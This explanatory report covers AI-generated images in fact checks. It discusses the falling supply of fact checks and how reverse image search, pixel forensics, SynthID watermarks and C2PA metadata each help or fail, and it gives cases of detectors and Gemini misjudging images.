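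Trends within a single source are better evidence, and they all show increases. *VERITAS* shows a steady rise, the monthly number of notes about AI content on X has grown, and Full Fact went from four suspected cases in a month to at least 27 within a year. But changes in how data is collected can also affect these trends. In early 2026, for example, the share of claims with media jumped because Rothermel and colleagues improved their downloading software.

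### Fewer fact checks

The supply of fact checks has also changed since AMMeBa. Meta ended its US fact-checking programme in January 2025, which forced several outlets to cut back, according to an International Fact-Checking Network newsletter. The newsletter also reported that Google had withdrawn its long-running support for Full Fact. The Duke Reporters' Lab's 2026 census found fewer active projects than before.

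Rothermel and colleagues found that the number of new ClaimReview entries rose until the first quarter of 2025 and has fallen since. The peak came before Google announced that June that it would stop displaying ClaimReview in search results, so the decision probably did not start the decline, though it may have added to it. Google still makes the entries available through a separate tool for software developers, which supplied part of the *VERITAS* data. The drop in entries may not mean an equal drop in fact-checking, because a publisher that stops adding the markup disappears from the count even if it publishes as many articles as before.

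When fact checkers publish fewer articles, the share about AI can rise without any increase in AI content. For example, 200 articles about AI make up 20% of 1,000 fact checks but 25% of 800. The loss of Meta's money could also change which claims American fact checkers choose, since the programme paid them to review posts on Meta's platforms. In the *VERITAS* data, Facebook's share of the original posts has declined while Instagram's has grown.

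Rothermel and colleagues plan to update *VERITAS* every quarter until at least the end of 2028, which could make it the longest continuous record of AI in fact checks. They say the updates could stop if, among other things, ClaimReview or the fact-checking organisations themselves shut down.

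## What the results mean for tracing an image's origin

Most of the false images in AMMeBa misled through a caption or added text, so a tool that only detects AI would have been little use against them. Fact checkers can also look for earlier copies of an image, signs of editing, or a record that a camera or image generator attached to the file. AMMeBa's results give some idea of how often each method could work.

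### Four methods

In a reverse image search, a fact checker uploads all or part of a picture to a search engine. The engine turns it into a numerical description of its visual content, compares that with the images in its index, and returns web pages where similar images appear. The fact checker then looks through those pages for an older copy, an unaltered version, or a more reliable caption. The search fails if the index contains no other copy. According to Dufour and colleagues, it can also work poorly for images that are mostly text or diagrams, because they contain less information than photographs and many of them share the same elements.

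Pixel forensics needs only the image file. A camera sensor leaves a faint pattern of noise in a photograph, and saving the file usually leaves traces of compression. Forensic software looks for places where the noise or compression is inconsistent. For example, a shark pasted into a flooded subway may have different noise from the water around it. AI image generators also leave statistical traces. The software typically gives a score or a map of suspicious areas. Resizing the image or compressing it again can destroy the evidence.

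Google's SynthID watermark is a signal in the image that people can't see but a matching detector can read. A fact checker can upload an image to the detector to check for the signal. If the detector finds it, that is strong evidence that an AI tool made or edited the image. A negative result proves little, because the image may come from a generator or editing tool that adds no watermark, or adds one the detector can't read.

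C2PA metadata also depends on the tool that made the image. Under this standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a camera, editing program or image generator attaches a record of what it did. It also adds a cryptographic signature so that other software can check whether anyone has tampered with the record. Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* explains that photos from Google's Pixel 10 phone, for example, include details of edits and any use of generative AI.

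The metadata record is more informative than a watermark but easier to lose. In a help page quoted by The Verge Today, OpenAI warned that most social media platforms removed metadata from uploaded images and that taking a screenshot could remove it too.

### Three cases

| Method | Real photo with a false caption | Fully AI-generated image | Screenshot of a post containing either |
|---|---|---|---|
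| Reverse image search | Often finds earlier copies with the true context | May find earlier copies, but no original photograph | Works better if the fact checker crops out everything except the picture |
| Pixel forensics | Finds nothing wrong with the pixels | May find traces of the generator | Has less to work with after resizing and compression |
| Watermark | Normally finds nothing | Finds a signal if the generator added one that the detector can read | May still find the signal in an AI-generated picture |
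| C2PA metadata | May confirm the camera and any edits | May identify the generator | Usually missing |

Reverse image search could expose the false claim that a photo of Singapore's Marina Bay Sands showed a hotel in Nakuru, Kenya. The building is famous, so a search should find plenty of pictures that name it correctly. Forensic software would find no signs of editing, because the deception is in the caption.

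Suppose the photographer's phone had attached C2PA metadata. A valid record could show that a camera took the picture and that nobody had edited it. Both facts are compatible with the false caption, and some readers might take them as support for it. A trustworthy location in the record would show that the caption was false, and a date could expose an old photo presented as new. But neither would help against a caption that called a celebration a riot.

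A fully AI-generated image has no original for a search to find, but finding earlier copies can be enough to disprove a claim about what it shows. In May 2026, people shared a picture of a crowd and said it showed the Unite the Kingdom march on 16 May. Full Fact pointed out in *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* that the picture had been online since at least February. Others thought it showed a Shakira concert on Copacabana Beach in Brazil, but that was on 2 May, so the February copies ruled it out too.

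The picture also had a SynthID watermark, which was useful confirmation, but the dates were enough to refute both captions and would have been even for a real photograph. The watermark by itself would not have ruled out that someone had used AI to touch up a real picture of the march.

A screenshot adds a frame, buttons and text around the picture, and it creates a new file without the old metadata. The layout often shows which platform the post came from, which tells a fact checker where to look for it. If the post supposedly came from a well-known person, the fact checker can search that person's account. Not finding the post there doesn't prove the screenshot is fake, since the person may have deleted the post.

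### How often the methods run into trouble

Forensic software generally needs images that look like ordinary photographs, but complex images such as collages and screenshots were more common in AMMeBa. Dufour and colleagues say their figures for screenshots are almost certainly too low because their criteria for the label were strict.

Text-recognition software found text in about 80% of the images. Text was rarest in AI-generated images and in basic images generally, and nearly always present in screenshots. Raters usually judged the text relevant to the false claim, which gives fact checkers words to search for. But a forensic tool that detected added text would show only that someone had edited the image, not whether the text was true.

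In most context manipulations, the false context was part of the image. A tool that compared an image only with the post's caption would therefore miss many of them. It may miss fewer than the count suggests, because Dufour and colleagues defined this group broadly.

Photos of screens made up less than 5% of images, but they are especially hard to analyse. When someone photographs a fake on a monitor, the new file has the consistent noise of a real camera photo. Rephotographing can also destroy traces of the original editing. Dufour and colleagues doubt that most people do this to evade detection, and suggest that some may not know how to take a screenshot. C2PA metadata could make the problem worse, because a phone that signs its photos would attach a valid record to a picture of a fake on a screen.

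Fact checks of images often mentioned a reverse image search, and those that did almost always reported that it had worked. This is weak evidence of the real success rate, because fact checkers have little reason to write about searches that found nothing.

For content manipulations, raters also noted whether the fact check showed the original, unmanipulated image. The share that did was already falling, and it fell more steeply in 2023 as AI-generated images became common. Dufour and colleagues think the lack of originals for AI images may explain part of this decline. As a hypothetical example, if fact checks showed an original for half of all conventional edits and for no AI images, a rise in AI's share of content manipulations from 2% to 30% would lower the share with an original from 49% to 35%. This would happen even if fact checkers were as good at finding originals as before.

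Dufour and colleagues conclude that tools need to consider context and compare an image with its other versions online. They expect software to be able to detect some false dates and locations automatically when other documents contain the same image. But they warn that "the simplicity of a manipulation does not imply simplicity of detection", partly because many images only imply the false claim. Finding the original portrait of Janice Rogers Brown, for example, would not be enough, because software would still have to work out what the text implies about her and then check whether that is true.

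### Tools that look for context

Google already had simpler tools of this kind before AMMeBa came out. In 2023, Google's *3 new ways to check images and sources online* introduced "About this image", which helps people see where else a picture appears. The example was a photo of a crooked house in Sopot, Poland, that looks digitally altered but shows a real building. Google also added image search to Fact Check Explorer, its search tool for fact checks.

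In July 2025, Google DeepMind announced Backstory, an experimental tool built on the Gemini model. A user supplies an image and a question, and Backstory checks whether AI generated the image, whether anyone has altered it, and when and where it has appeared online. It then writes a report and can answer further questions. Sud and Bregler (2025) explain in *Exploring the context of online images with Backstory* that identifying an image as AI-generated usually doesn't show whether it is trustworthy. A real photo can appear out of context, and an AI-generated picture can illustrate a true story.

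This is close to what the AMMeBa paper recommended, and some of the same people were involved. Christoph Bregler co-wrote AMMeBa, as did Mevan Babakar, Nikki Hariri and Nicholas Dufour, who are credited on Backstory. But the announcement doesn't mention AMMeBa, so the overlap in staff doesn't establish that the study led to the tool.

Sud and Bregler gave no figures for Backstory's accuracy. They said Google was working with trusted testers, including content creators and information specialists. By June 2026, Google's *SynthID Detector & Backstory onboarding form* limited applications to active journalists and verification professionals with a corporate email address, so most people who come across a suspicious image could not use Backstory.

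Searching for context can also produce bad answers. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) describes a test in which the charity took screenshots from misleading videos it had already checked and searched for them with Google Lens, an image search tool. For at least ten of the videos, the AI-written summary above the results did not identify what was inaccurate. These videos supposedly showed events such as the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and the Air India crash of June 2025. If most copies of a video online have the same false caption, a tool that summarises them may repeat it.

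### Watermarks in practice

Google introduced its SynthID watermark in 2023, but for some time the public had no way to check for it. In November 2025, Google let anyone upload an image to the Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI had made it. By then, Google had watermarked more than 20 billion pieces of content, according to Kohli and Richardson's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (2025). Google also began attaching C2PA metadata to images from its Nano Banana Pro generator. OpenAI started adding SynthID watermarks to its images in May 2026, alongside their C2PA metadata.

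The two systems complement each other because a watermark can survive when a platform removes the metadata. In July 2026, a fake picture of US Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread widely on social media. Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reported that the watermark was still there after people had taken screenshots of the picture and shared them on several platforms. This is encouraging evidence that SynthID can survive ordinary resharing, but one picture is not enough to tell how often it does.

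Fact checkers now rely on SynthID a good deal. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) used a watermark from OpenAI's tools to show that a picture of the British home secretary was fake. Snopes said SynthID appears in practically all its articles debunking fake images, but advised against using it as the only evidence.

On 7 October 2026, Google opened its separate SynthID Detector for images, video and audio to everyone (Constantin, 2026, *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*). It recognises only content from the tools of Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. It would miss a fake from any other generator unless the fake's maker had also used one of those companies' tools at some stage.

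### When detectors are wrong

Some of the errors came from the chatbot that reports the result. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini about a doctored White House photo. Gemini first said that Google's AI tools had manipulated it, but in the third test said that the image was not made with Google's AI.

That July, Maarten Schenk of the fact-checking site Lead Stories found a more specific fault, in which Gemini repeated its first answer when asked about a second item in the same chat. For *Warning*, Schenk (2026) used an AI-generated picture of a robot, a phone photo of a real person, and a video of each. In four separate chats, Schenk uploaded one item, asked Gemini whether it had a SynthID watermark, then uploaded its counterpart and asked again. Gemini gave the same answer both times in every chat, so it treated the real photo as AI-generated when the robot picture came first,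 and the robot picture as real when the order was reversed. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the problem, and the site's own tests appeared to confirm this.

Gemini can also misinterpret an image made with Google's own tools. For *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) used those tools to generate a picture of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, a McDonald's character. Gemini identified Grimace as fake but described the rest as a real photo. Kohli and Richardson had explained that Gemini combines the watermark check with its own reasoning, so a user may be unable to tell which part of an answer comes from the watermark.

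The errors that Full Fact found are more worrying for fact checkers, who treat a watermark as strong evidence. On 21 October 2026, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the detector after the investigation. The posters' denials don't rule out AI, since someone can use an AI editing feature without realising it, and five cases don't show how often the detector is wrong. But if the images were real, the detector could have led a fact checker to wrongly accuse a politician of faking a photograph.

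Detectors that look for general signs of AI rather than a watermark have a similar problem. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found that some of these detectors flagged real images as AI-generated. Rawad Baroud, chief executive of ZeroGPT, which makes one such detector, told NewsGuard in May 2026 that the errors could be caused by resizing, compression, blur, high contrast and unusual lighting. Baroud said the last three were often present in news images from conflict zones.

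ScamAI, another company that NewsGuard contacted, advertises a detection accuracy of 95.3%. Even if that figure held for both real and AI-generated images, about a fifth of the images the tool flagged would not be AI-generated if it were used on images like those in the data from X, where about 16% were AI-generated. Among 1,000 such images, it would correctly flag about 152 and wrongly flag about 39. The proportion of false alarms would be higher for war photographs if these confuse detectors as often as Baroud suggests.
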